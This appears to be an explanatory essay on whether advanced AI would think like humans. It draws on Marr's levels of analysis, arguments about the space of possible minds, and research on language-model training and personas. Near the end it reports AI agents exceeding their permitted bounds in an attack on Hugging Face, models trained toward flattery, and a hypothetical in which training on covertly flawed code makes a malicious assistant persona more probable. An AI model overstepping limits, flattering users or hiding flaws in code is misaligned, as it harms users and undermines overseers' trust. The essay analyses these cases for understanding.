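# Would advanced AI think like people, and why do early predictions about new machines mislead?

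## What it means for a machine to think like a person

Since research on artificial intelligence (AI) began, people have asked whether a machine that could do what people do would also think like them. The question became practical in the 2020s, when companies released assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These assistants run on language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. Some researchers expect their successors to have minds quite unlike ours, and others expect fairly familiar ones. In 2026 the question divided researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. Both sides are making predictions about machines that nobody has built yet, and such predictions have a poor record. Many early predictions about computers were wrong about timing, what the machines would be used for, or what kind of thing they would be.

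The question of whether AI would think like people is about its *cognitive character*, meaning its methods, concepts, errors and aims, rather than how much it can do. A machine can resemble people in one of these and not in another, so two people who disagree about whether AI "thinks like us" may be talking about different things.

### One sum, three levels of description

The standard way of separating these things comes from David Marr, a computational neuroscientist who worked on vision. Marr (1982) held that to understand any device that processes information, one has to describe it at three levels: the problem it solves and why it solves that problem, the method it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the method. His example was a supermarket cash register. The problem it solves has to be addition, because shoppers expect that the order of the goods won't change the total, that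 buying nothing will cost nothing, and that a refund will cancel a purchase. This is true whatever method or parts the register uses.

To add 28 and 17 with a pencil, most people start on the right. They add 8 and 7 to get 15, write the 5 and carry the 1. Then they add 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4, so the answer is 45.

The sum 28 + 17 can also be done on a soroban, the Japanese abacus. As Buskell (2020) describes it in *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations*, each column stands for ones, tens, hundreds and so on, and has four lower beads worth one unit each and one upper bead worth five. A bead counts when the user pushes it towards the bar in the middle, so 28 is two lower beads in the tens column, and the upper bead plus three lower beads in the ones. To add 17, the user first adds the 10 by pushing up one more bead in the tens. The ones column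 has only one free bead left, so the user adds the 7 by adding ten and taking away three, which means pushing one more bead up in the tens and three beads down in the ones. That leaves four beads in the tens and the five-bead in the ones, or 45. The user needs to know that 7 is 3 short of 10, but not that 8 and 7 make 15.

Two systems can solve the same problem and reach the same answer by different methods. Their physical parts can vary separately from both the problem and the method. Marr pointed out that a child who adds from right to left and carries may be running the same algorithm as the wires and transistors of a cash register, and two engineers once used a children's wooden construction set to build a machine that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe.

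A single brain can also switch methods. Skilled abacus users learn to calculate without the abacus by moving the beads of an imagined one. *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2012), a study of children in India, found signs that they hold this image in visual memory as a row of separate columns. *Abacus in the Brain* describes a single case, an expert who lost her mental abacus after a stroke. As her skill returned, her brain activity during mental arithmetic shifted from language areas towards visual and spatial areas, and she reported moving from calculating in words to calculating in pictures.

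| Who or what adds | Method | Physical parts |
|---|---|---|
| Child with a pencil | Right to left, carrying | Brain, hand, paper |
| Cash register | Usually right to left, carrying | Wires and transistors |
| Soroban user | Bead moves: add ten, take back the difference | Brain, fingers, beads |
| Mental abacus expert | The same bead moves, imagined | Brain |

If we compare only the methods they use to do sums, a cash register is more like a schoolchild than an abacus expert is. People think in a range of ways, so a machine can closely resemble some people and differ greatly from others.

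### Concepts, errors and aims

Two systems can follow similar steps while sorting the world into different concepts, so their concepts need to be compared separately. Marr used numerals to show how a representation affects what is easy to see. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in ordinary notation, but powers of two are easier to recognize in binary. A mind's concepts presumably also make some facts easier to see and others harder.

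Psychologists study people's concepts by asking how similar two things are, and researchers can ask language models the same question. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that people rate two musical notes as less alike the further apart they are, except that the rating jumps back up at an octave. It reports the same pattern in language models, though they learned mostly from text and have never heard a note. In this case, people and language models have similar concepts despite very different physical parts and histories.

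Errors matter mainly as a clue to method, since different methods tend to produce different errors. Someone who forgets to carry in 28 + 17 gets 35, while overlooking the five-bead on an abacus gives 40. Marr used this kind of evidence against his own work. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed how the brain might match the images from the two eyes, but experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use that method. A second proposal for the same problem fitted people's performance much better.

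GPT-4, a language model from 2023, made some errors that looked human and others that didn't. When researchers asked it to count the letters in a list, Ku and colleagues report, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 appears more often in text. This doesn't look like a human error, since a person who can count to 30 can also count to 29. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these percentages are out of date. GPT-4 also made an error that people make. For any two events A and B, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) must equal zero. When researchers put GPT-4's probability estimates into sums like this one, the results differed from zero systematically, in much the same way as results from people's estimates. This similarity is weaker evidence of human-like thinking than it first seems, because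 a system that learns from human writing could pick up the error without the mental process that causes it in us.

Thinking like a person could also mean having similar aims. A bookkeeper and an embezzler add the same way, with the same concepts, and make the same slips, but they are trying to bring about different outcomes. For an AI system, the corresponding question is which outcomes its behaviour steers towards across many tasks, and competence at any one task is little evidence of that. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, treats "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs understand nothing at all" as two halves of one misconception, and traces both to failing to distinguish task competence from agency. On Lin's account, fluent prose is no evidence of beliefs or desires.

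### How a language model becomes an assistant

An engineer chose the method a cash register uses, but nobody chose the method inside a language model. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that Marr's levels can describe either the training process or the trained model it produces. People design the training process, but they have to discover how the trained model works. This explains Keller and Eisenmann's observation in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) that engineers know the chips, the sequence of matrix multiplications and the training objective, yet still fail to predict much of what the models do.

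The first phase is *pretraining*. Software splits a vast body of mostly human-written text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"). The network contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then applies a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* was 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if *p* was 0.01, it is about 4.6. The procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average penalty, and repeats this over the whole body of text. The resulting network can continue almost any document plausibly, but it is not yet a good assistant. It may answer a question with a list of further questions, because documents sometimes continue that way.

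*Post-training* turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of instructions paired with good responses. They also ask people to judge the model's outputs, and train it to produce more of what the judges prefer. This training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin counts it as another misconception to see post-training as a polite filter over an unchanged core.

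Training on human judgments is one form of *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The score can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a proof is valid or a program runs. Such a check doesn't measure whether a person would have approached the problem the same way.

Developers also train models to write out a *chain of thought*, intermediate text that comes before the answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can use the text to hold intermediate results, like the carried 1 in the pencil sum. The text reads like a person thinking aloud, but we can't tell from reading it whether it accurately describes the computation that leads to the answer.

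Finally, the developer builds the model into a product, with standing instructions, search tools, stored memory and perhaps the ability to operate other software. Lin attributes the familiar cautious assistant voice partly to these settings, so the voice is a poor guide to what happens inside the model. Products built on the same pretrained model can behave quite differently.

Later arguments depend on which phase shapes the model's thinking most. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, while reinforcement learning with an automatic check rewards it for getting a result that passes the check. If the balance between the two changes, evidence about one generation of models may not apply to the next.

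### Capability and consciousness are separate questions

The pencil and the soroban both gave 45. A test that marks only answers would score them equally and not show how they differ. Most AI benchmarks are like this, since they count how many hard problems a system solves. Keller and Eisenmann accept that benchmark results show a step change in ability, but add that there is still dispute over what the results reveal about the underlying cognition. A system could far surpass people while reasoning much as they do, or fall short of them while reasoning in a way no person would.

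Whether a machine is conscious, meaning whether it has experiences at all, is a separate question. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) describe the contrast as one between being and doing, and hold that either could in principle occur without the other. They also use Marr's levels to explain why experts have not reached agreement. A simulated calculator really does add, because adding depends only on the method, but a simulated hurricane makes nothing wet, because wetness depends on the physical parts. Theories of consciousness differ on whether consciousness is more like adding or more like wetness, so on some theories even a machine with a thoroughly human cognitive character might experience nothing.

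How an AI system thinks is relevant to its moral status (whether its interests should count for its own sake). We usually infer experience from behaviour. When an animal acts as if in pain, we don't suppose that it learned to do so by imitating creatures in pain, and its shared biology with us supports the inference. A language model did learn its human-like behaviour by imitation, as Chandaria and colleagues stress, so that behaviour is much weaker evidence of experience, and the inference has to rely on underlying similarities to us. Estimates differ depending on how much similarity is required and at which level. In their illustrative calculations for current language models, a generous reading of the evidence gave a probability of consciousness of about 0.40, and a sceptical reading gave 0.005. Shifting weight from the physical levels to behaviour and method raised the generous figure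 from about 0.10 to 0.79, with no change in the evidence. They present these numbers to show how much the assumptions matter, not as measurements. A mistake in either direction could do harm: people might divert resources to machines that feel nothing and hesitate to monitor them closely, or might cause suffering on a large scale without noticing.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

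We can use philosophical argument to show that minds very unlike ours are possible, and to identify pressures that would push a machine towards or away from human ways of thinking, but not to determine how strong those pressures will be in machines that engineers actually build. The historical record of predictions about computers shows how often forecasters erred and in which ways. That is a reason to hold a forecast less firmly, but not by itself a reason to move it in a particular direction. Although they are only two board games, chess and Go provide more direct evidence, because people made claims about how a machine would have to think in order to play well, and those claims could be checked against the strong machines that were built later.

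Experiments that give models and people the same tasks can directly compare their errors and, through similarity judgments, their concepts. Researchers can only infer method from these experiments, and imitation is always another possible explanation for a match. Measurements inside models give more direct evidence of method. Researchers can look for a *representation*, a pattern of activity that stands for something, and then alter it to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Ku and colleagues insist on that second step, because finding a pattern does not show that the model uses it. The results apply to the model tested, and later models may work differently. Expert forecasts do address later models. They can establish what informed people currently expect, but how reliable those expectations are depends on how accurate such people have been before.

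## Arguments that artificial minds may differ sharply from ours

The idea that a machine might think, but not as people do, is about as old as the electronic computer. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, raised it as a difficulty for his own proposal to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

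Turing's imitation game may be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would soon give himself away by his slow, inaccurate arithmetic, but this would hardly show that he couldn't think. Similarly, a machine might fail to pass for a man and still do something that deserves to be called thinking, though "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection very strong, and replied only that it needn't trouble us if a machine could play the game well.

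The objection assumes that thinking is not, by definition, done the human way, and that a machine could get the results of thinking by some other method. Both premises are hard to deny, since a person using a Japanese abacus and a child with a pencil already do the same sum differently. But they imply only that a machine with unfamiliar methods is possible.

Even a machine that plays Turing's imitation game well could use unfamiliar methods. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and gets the answer 105,621 after about thirty seconds. The correct total is 105,721. A person who adds from right to left and forgets to carry into the hundreds column would make this mistake. A program could give the same answer by working out the right total at once, subtracting 100 and waiting half a minute.

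In 1950, the word "computer" could still mean a person who calculated by fixed rules. Turing wrote that to program a machine to do such a person's job, one has to ask him how he does it and translate his answer into instructions. A machine programmed this way uses a human method. But Turing also wanted to allow for machines that work although their builders can't satisfactorily describe how, because they built them largely by experiment. Language models are machines of this second kind, so they may not use human methods.

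### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman published *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, and his phrase has framed much of the discussion since. Murray Shanahan, who works on cognitive robotics, explains in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018) that the space includes animal and extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build. Traits that go together in people could occur separately in other minds. For example, Shanahan imagines an AI that is aware of its surroundings but has no emotions and can't suffer.

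Sloman wanted researchers to find out how the space of possible minds is organised. According to Roman Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman thought this space contained many discontinuities, so we can't divide things neatly into those with minds and those without, or arrange them in one smooth series. Sloman's later work *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* linked different sorts of mind to their niches, meaning the sets of requirements they meet, so on this view we have to understand those requirements to understand a mind.

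In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Eliezer Yudkowsky warns against generalising about AI. He draws all human minds as a tiny dot inside a large sphere of possible minds, because members of one sexually reproducing species can't differ much from one another. He argues that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, so knowing that something is an AI tells us very little about it.

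Yudkowsky also considers all the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. There are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion strings of that length, so a claim that all these minds do something has up to that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them does it has as many chances to be true. He concludes that we should avoid saying either that all minds do something or that none do.

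But these "chances" are not independent, and some generalisations hold for every mind in the set. For example, none could have a random list of two trillion bits built in, because the list alone would take more space than the whole design. His modest conclusion is still good advice. To know what a mind will do, he says, we have to look at how it is made and what follows from that.

Even if human minds fill only a tiny part of the space of possible minds, it doesn't follow that an AI will almost certainly fall outside that part. Yampolskiy's treatment of minds as programs helps to show why. Any program is a string of ones and zeros, and any such string is a number, so he can list possible minds as one lists whole numbers. To prove that the list never ends, he takes a mind with a favourite number *N*, copies it, and changes only the favourite number, to *N* + 1, a step that can be repeated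 forever. He describes human minds, of which about 100 billion have ever existed, as a small subset of fixed size within this list.

But the same proof works if we start with an exact software copy of a person. Repeatedly changing that copy's favourite number gives infinitely many possible minds that think just as that person does, so there is no obvious sense in which human-like minds are a small fraction of the total. We also can't pick from an infinite list with every item equally likely, because the probabilities would add up to more than one if each were the same positive number, and to zero if each were zero. To say that human-like minds are rare, we have to give some minds more weight than others, and the space of possible minds doesn't determine those weights.

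We could avoid the infinities by limiting the length of the programs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human-like designs then make up one in a trillion. If engineers drew a design at random, the chance of a human-like one would be one in a trillion. But suppose they use a process that copies human text, and that this process yields a human-like design half the time. The chance is now one in two, although the space is exactly as large as before. In general,

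$$P(H) = \sum_{d \in H} q(d),$$

where *H* is the set of human-like designs and *q*(*d*) is the probability that the process produces design *d*. The size of the space determines the answer only if *q* is the same for every design.

In written English, for example, 26 letters and a space allow about 10<sup>143</sup> strings of 100 characters. Almost all are gibberish, but people writing English rarely produce gibberish. Yampolskiy does describe a way to search the whole space of possible minds, by going through the numbers in order and checking whether each one encodes a mind. Nobody builds AI this way, and he points out that no general method could do the checking.

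The objection shows that the size of the space of possible minds isn't enough to predict whether AI will be human-like. We also need to know something about the process that picks from that space. The objection doesn't show that AI will be human-like, because another process, such as one that rewards programs only for passing automatic checks, might produce human-like designs one time in a thousand. Yampolskiy sorts minds by origin into those copied from existing minds, those that evolved and those that someone designed. A language model doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups, because its training copies what people wrote but not the brains that wrote it.

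Since the space of possible minds covers every way a mind could be built, the argument applies to methods, concepts, errors and aims, but only as a claim about what is possible. Yampolskiy cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any goals. If that is true, a brilliant machine could have a goal no person has ever had. The thesis does not establish which goals a particular kind of training tends to produce.

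Yampolskiy also argues that some minds must be beyond our understanding, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and we couldn't fully represent other minds, which could have more. This is right if understanding a mind means keeping track of all its possible states, but we rarely understand anything that way. The Manchester computer that Turing described in 1950 had about 2<sup>165,000</sup> possible states, and people could follow what it was doing from its table of instructions. A better reason for pessimism would be that a machine used concepts we can't express, but whether one does has to be measured.

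### Many dimensions of intelligence

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, not a ladder on which machines will climb past us. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and there is no evidence that parrots, dolphins, horses and octopuses can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Evolution gave people one particular mixture. Engineers will make others, because a machine that can do what we can't is worth more than one that repeats what we can do. Kelly concludes that artificial minds will mostly be unlike ours. He compares them to aircraft. Birds flap their wings, but engineers bolted propellers to a fixed wing and created a kind of flying that did not exist in nature.

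Intelligence plausibly has many dimensions, but the examples mostly concern how much a creature can do. A person with a prodigious memory also has an unusual set of abilities, but may think much as the rest of us do. The aircraft is a better example because it flies by a different method from birds, although it still has wings.

The argument also holds only if the abilities vary independently, so that engineers can mix them at will. But Kelly describes them as dependent on one another, and if learning one tends to bring others, some mixtures will be much easier to make than others. He expected many of the new ways of thinking to be narrow and suited to specific jobs, but language models acquired a wide range of abilities together, largely from one body of human writing. In an earlier piece for the website Edge, where he predicted that thinking machines would "think different", Kelly allowed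 that some traits of human thought would be common, as bilateral symmetry is among animals. He didn't say which traits, and the argument from many dimensions provides no way to identify them.

Kelly also infers from the physical limits of computers that only something very like wet brain tissue could think very like a person. In theory, one general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given unlimited memory and time. Real machines have neither, so two systems made of very different materials won't run the same computation at the same speed.

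This doesn't follow, because minds can run at different speeds and still use the same method. Yampolskiy imagines an endless series of minds that run the same program with longer and longer pauses after each step. He counts them as different minds, but they all solve problems in the same way. Turing made a similar point about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a computer made of wheels and cards. It would have run about 100 times slower than the Manchester machine, but all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, so he thought that using electricity could have no theoretical importance. Kelly could fairly make the weaker claim that the materials affect which methods are quick, and that a thinker with little time will tend to use the quick ones.

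### Different limits, different methods

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Thomas Griffiths (2020) works out in detail how limits could shape a mind. He starts from the most abstract of Marr's three levels of analysis, the problem a system solves, and argues that people face all their problems with limited time, computation and communication. We have well under a million hours for all our learning. Each of us has one brain of fixed capacity, and we can't copy its contents into another.

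Many features of human thought look like ways of coping with these limits. People must learn to recognise a tiger from a few examples, because they wouldn't survive thousands of encounters. Learning from so few examples requires strong *inductive biases*, which are whatever influences a learner's conclusions apart from the data. Limited computation leads us to break problems into parts and set subgoals. Because we can't copy brains, we rely on language, teaching and institutions to pass on knowledge and preserve it after its discoverers die.

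Machines needn't have the same limits as people. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens of text, and Griffiths calculates that a person speaking nonstop at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to say as much. Developers can also give a machine more processors or copy what it has learned directly into another machine. Griffiths concludes that we might expect machines without these limits to lack the human traits that result from them.

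He illustrates this with the Rubik's cube. Researchers have used computers to show that any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn, and storing them takes a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, but their method fits in a booklet. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred short sequences and work through subgoals, such as finishing one side first.

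Griffiths describes the trade-off with a theory called rational metareasoning. A thinker should choose the computation *c* with the highest value of

$$\max_a E_{p_c(x|a)}(u(x)) - \text{cost}(c).$$

Here *a* is an action, *x* is an outcome, *u*(*x*) is how good that outcome is, and *p<sub>c</sub>*(*x*|*a*) is the probability the thinker gives to *x* after the computation. The whole expression is how well you expect to do after thinking, minus a penalty for the thinking itself.

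Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an exact search leads to a result worth 100 points and a rule of thumb leads to one worth 80. For a person, the effort involved reduces the value of the search by 60 points and the rule by 5, leaving 40 and 75. For a machine that needs a hundredth of the effort, the search is worth 99.4 points and the rule 79.95. The person should therefore use the rule and the machine should search, although both have the same problem and aim.

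But the difference depends on how hard the problem is. If the exact search would take 10,000 from a person, it would take 100 from the machine and leave it with nothing, so the machine should use the rule of thumb too. Yampolskiy observes that physical limits rule out brute force for most real problems, whatever a mind is made of, and that minds with limited resources have to simplify. Today's language models break problems into parts when they write out a chain of thought. On hard enough problems, machines' limits may push them towards some of the same methods people use.

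Griffiths qualifies this by listing cases in which machines would face limits like ours. Software for individual users has to learn quickly from each new user, and some sciences have little data. A space probe would come closest to our situation, since it has to act alone with little power and a slow radio link to Earth. The difference in learning is also less stark than the figure for GPT-3 suggests. He proposes that evolution did something like pretraining for us, so a child doesn't start from nothing.

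A more serious weakness is that a trait can have more than one cause. Griffiths argues that people need language because they can't copy brains. Developers can copy a language model, but it still has language because they trained it on ours. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, relies mainly on the human origin of the training data in his reply to claims that AI will be alien. The three limits give us good reason to expect unfamiliar methods from a machine that has plentiful data and computation and isn't trained to copy people. A machine that is trained to copy people may pick up habits that come from human limits without having those limits. In either case, we can't infer much about the machine's goals from the limits.

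### Different training, different aims

Two arguments by people who have trained language models are mainly about aims. Both start from the fact that these models come from a very different process than we do. But different processes can produce similar results. A cash register designed by engineers and a child taught by teachers both usually add from right to left and carry. So we need to know what in the process would make the models different.

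Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, traces the differences between animal minds and language models to what the processes that shaped them reward. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy (2025) says that natural selection rewarded animals for surviving and reproducing in a dangerous world, which gave them fear, anger, a drive for status, and a great deal of brainpower devoted to dealing with one another. Language models are products of what he calls commercial evolution. Most of their training signal comes from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for completing tasks, which he thinks gives them an urge to guess what a task really requires. Companies also favour the versions that keep users coming back, which encourages flattery. He also expects models to have more uneven abilities than animals, because an animal that fails at something vital may die and a model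 won't.

Karpathy assumes that minds acquire the traits their training rewards, so different rewards should lead to different traits, especially different aims and patterns of error. He thinks differences in reward matter more than differences in hardware or learning algorithm, because the objective determines where training leads in the long run.

But the first item on Karpathy's list for language models is a reason to expect some similarity to us. To predict human text well, a model has to predict what frightened, angry and ambitious people write, so its training rewards it for reproducing much of what natural selection gave us. Karpathy concedes that this keeps the models rooted in animal intelligence. That wouldn't make a model similar to any one person. He calls it a "shape shifter", and the same network must be able to continue both a physicist's lecture and a teenager's diary.

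Unfamiliar rewards can also produce familiar human traits, such as the flattery people learn when their living depends on approval. And because training always stops at some point, habits from pretraining might survive the later phases even if endless reinforcement learning would eventually have removed them. So how strong the argument is depends on how much of each kind of training a model gets and how durable the effects of pretraining are.

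The word "alien" in the title of a September 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests a stronger conclusion than his argument has. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence. It is "grown more than designed".
2. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of *generalisation*, which is how a system extends what it has learned to situations it hasn't met before.
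3. Therefore we can't assume that a machine will hold human principles by default, or that it will extend them to new situations as a person would.

I think of the conclusion as a statement about our ignorance.

Without a theory of generalisation, we can't assume that machines will extend principles as people do, or that they will extend them in an inhuman way. This uncertainty is already a problem for a developer who has to decide whether to trust a system in a new situation.

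Pachocki gives an example from 2026, when OpenAI's agents, which are models that can operate software by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents respected a boundary against manipulating people, but they took other actions that were out of bounds and went against the spirit of the values they had learned in other settings. The example concerns concepts as well as aims, because a system that has learned "don't trick people" will act differently from one that has learned "don't go where you have no permission". Most decent people who accept the narrower rule would see that the reasons for it support the broader one. But people also follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, so this incident alone can't show that the agents generalise in a way no human would.

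Pachocki describes two ways developers currently try to give models good values. They can reward behaviour that fits a written set of principles, which works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. Or they can build on what the model learned from human text, for instance by steering it towards the better characters it can imitate. This second approach relies on the model's likeness to people, and he doubts that the likeness will survive enough further training. A model may start with well-meaning thoughts, but training on very hard objectives can teach it to distort them to suit the goal. If he is right, reinforcement learning can erode human values that a model picked up in pretraining. This process is less alien than its result, since people also talk themselves into believing that what they want is right.

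## Arguments that artificial minds may come to resemble ours

One argument is that artificial minds, however they are built, have to work in the same world as ours. A robot catching a ball has to deal with the same gravity as a child. If a problem has only one good solution, people and machines that solve it well will arrive at it, even if they learned it differently. Two other arguments start from what it takes to have beliefs at all, and from the human writing that language models learn from.

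### Problems with one best answer

Suppose you want to know the width of a box, and you can both see it and feel it. Sight and touch are each right on average, but each has random errors, and the errors in one are unrelated to the errors in the other. The variance, which is the average of the squared errors, is 1 for sight and 4 for touch. If you give sight a weight of *w* and touch a weight of 1 − *w*, the variance of your combined estimate is

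$$w^2 \times 1 + (1-w)^2 \times 4.$$

Equal weights give 1.25, which is worse than the 1 you would get by ignoring touch. Giving sight a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2 produces the lowest possible value, 0.8. So if the box looks 10 centimetres wide and feels 15, your best estimate is 11.

This calculation doesn't depend on brains or computers, so the same weights are best for a person, a robot or an octopus. People use weights close to these. Marc Ernst and Martin Banks reported in 2002 that volunteers judging the height of a ridge by sight and touch relied more on touch as the picture got noisier, by about the amount this kind of calculation gives. A robot's designer would choose the same weights without having heard of the experiment.

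But this determines only the answer, which robots could reach in different ways. One robot could store both variances and calculate the weights from them. Another could adjust its weights by trial and error, without a figure for either variance. A third could average the readings from five detectors, four for sight and one for touch, which gives sight four-fifths of the weight without calculating any weights. We couldn't distinguish these robots by their estimates. In Marr's terms, they solve the same problem by different methods.

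A changing problem does restrict what goes on inside a system. If someone dims the lights, sight becomes less reliable and the best weights change, so a robot that copes well must contain something that varies with how reliable its sight is. The shared problem then pushes different systems towards a shared concept, though each could still represent it differently. (Whether separately trained networks do arrive at similar representations is something researchers can measure.)

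Two systems also have to share the details of a problem, or their best answers will differ. If the errors in sight and touch have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for touch in this example falls to zero. If overestimating the width is worse than underestimating it, the best estimate is below 11 centimetres. Griffiths's argument about human limits is largely that people and machines face different trade-offs. Some problems also have more than one best answer, such as which side of the road to drive on, and for these the argument gives no reason to expect likeness.

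The argument also takes the system's aim as given. Information and money help with almost any aim, so very different machines might want both, as people do, but they could want them for any purpose.

### What it takes to have beliefs

Some philosophers have argued that we couldn't recognise a mind completely unlike ours as a mind. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. If the speaker says "blick" whenever it rains, the word could mean that it is raining, or it could mean that the sun is shining and the speaker is always wrong. To make any progress, the interpreter has to assume that the speaker is mostly right and consistent by the interpreter's own standards.

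Davidson called this the principle of charity, and he thought interpreters must follow it. Even disagreeing with someone requires sharing many beliefs with them. If someone says that whales are fish, we can take this as a mistake about whales only if they have enough true beliefs about whales for the word to refer to them. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson concluded that we can't make sense of a way of thinking that we couldn't translate into our own at all.

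Daniel Dennett reached a similar view by asking how we predict what things will do. We can treat a chess program as a rational player and expect it to take an undefended queen, even if we know nothing about its code. Dennett called this the intentional stance. We work out what a system ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. He held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail this way has beliefs, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it "really" does. On this view, a thoroughly irrational system would have no beliefs.

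Both arguments rely on what an interpreter can do, so they seem to limit only which minds we can recognise. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel pointed out that people with a permanent mental age of nine can't understand Maxwell's equations. If everyone were like that, the equations would still be true and other beings might still understand them. We could be similarly unable to understand some machines. Davidson's defenders can answer that such people share most of their beliefs with other adults, so their minds aren't completely alien to each other. This is fair, but a machine with a few important concepts that we can't grasp would be alien enough to matter.

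The argument limits minds themselves only if having beliefs consists in being interpretable, as Dennett holds. Even then, engineers could build a machine that fell outside the limit. It might run a power station very well through internal states that we couldn't interpret as beliefs and would need another word for.

The limit also allows for many kinds of mind. Murderers and conspiracy theorists are largely rational in Davidson's sense, since most of their beliefs are ordinary ones about everyday things. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would be easy to predict from the intentional stance, and the chess program is predictable whatever method it uses to choose moves. So the argument hardly constrains aims or methods. At most it implies that a thinker must be right about some things and share some concepts with us.

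If we can interpret a machine only by assuming that it is rational by our standards, we will tend to find familiar beliefs in it, and some of that familiarity will come from our assumption. This gives us a reason to be careful with evidence from conversation.

### Learning from human records

The philosopher Andy Clark (2015), in *You Are What You Eat*, forecast that learning machines would think in more "recognizably human" ways as they learned more. He was replying to people who expected alien intelligence because engineers couldn't read what such machines had learned. Clark agreed that what the machines learned would be hard to read, but didn't think this made it alien.

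His reason was what he called the "big data food chain". A machine with general intelligence needs a great many general facts about the world, and the largest available store of them is what people have put online. To make sense of this material, the machine has to find the objects and properties that best account for it. People have already divided the world into objects and properties in the words they write and the pictures they take. They post about dogs, not about the object made up of the left half of a dog and the lamp post behind it, so a machine that learned from their posts would do well to have a concept of a dog.

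Clark also considered the objection that human understanding requires a human body. He thought a machine could learn to appreciate football from the records of people who play and watch it. Perhaps emotions depend on gut feelings and a bodily response to danger, but these too have left traces in what people write.

As Clark predicted, the language models of the 2020s learned mostly from human records. They have some human-like concepts, such as the similarity of musical notes an octave apart. But a machine can learn a concept without adopting the attitudes of the people who use it, just as a historian of witch trials has to understand what the judges believed but doesn't have to share their desire to punish witches. Clark also suggested that machines might turn on us only in "all-too-familiar" ways, which we could hopefully avoid by giving them respect and freedom. That is a claim about what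 machines would want, and their having human concepts isn't enough to support it.

Clark called his forecast tentative and noted one possible difference between machines and people. A machine with access to the records of huge numbers of people might come to model us less as individuals than as one complicated system. His argument also depends on what the machine learns from, so it gives less reason to expect a machine to resemble us if it learns mainly from its own attempts to solve problems.

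### The persona selection model

A model trained on many people's writing could imitate any of them, so Clark's argument doesn't explain why an AI assistant usually acts like one fairly consistent character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). All three work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and they credit the basic idea to several earlier writers.

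One argument starts from what it takes to predict a story. Suppose Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it too. To continue the story plausibly, a language model has to represent what Linda believes and what David wants. The characters that a model learns to simulate in this way are called *personas*. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more carefully as whatever stays constant across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because the person and the situation together predict the writing.

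The next step is to give a pretrained model a document laid out as a conversation between a user and an AI assistant. The model continues the document, and the user reads the continuation as the assistant's answer. So the Assistant (capitalized to refer to the character) is a character in a text, like David. At first, the model's predictions allow for many possible Assistants, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones.

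Post-training then provides evidence about which hypothesis is right. When developers train the model to give the answer *y* to the message *x*, the characters who would have said *y* become more probable:

$$P(\text{character} \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, \text{character}) \times P(\text{character}).$$

In a hypothetical example, developers train a model on answers in which the Assistant puts a security flaw into a program without telling the user.

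| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing the flaw | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and helpful | 90% | 0.1% | 9% | 0.03% |
| Careless | 9% | 5% | 43% | 8% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 48% | 92% |

The examples contain only code, but they have made a malicious Assistant much more probable, and a malicious character will also give bad advice about medicine or money.

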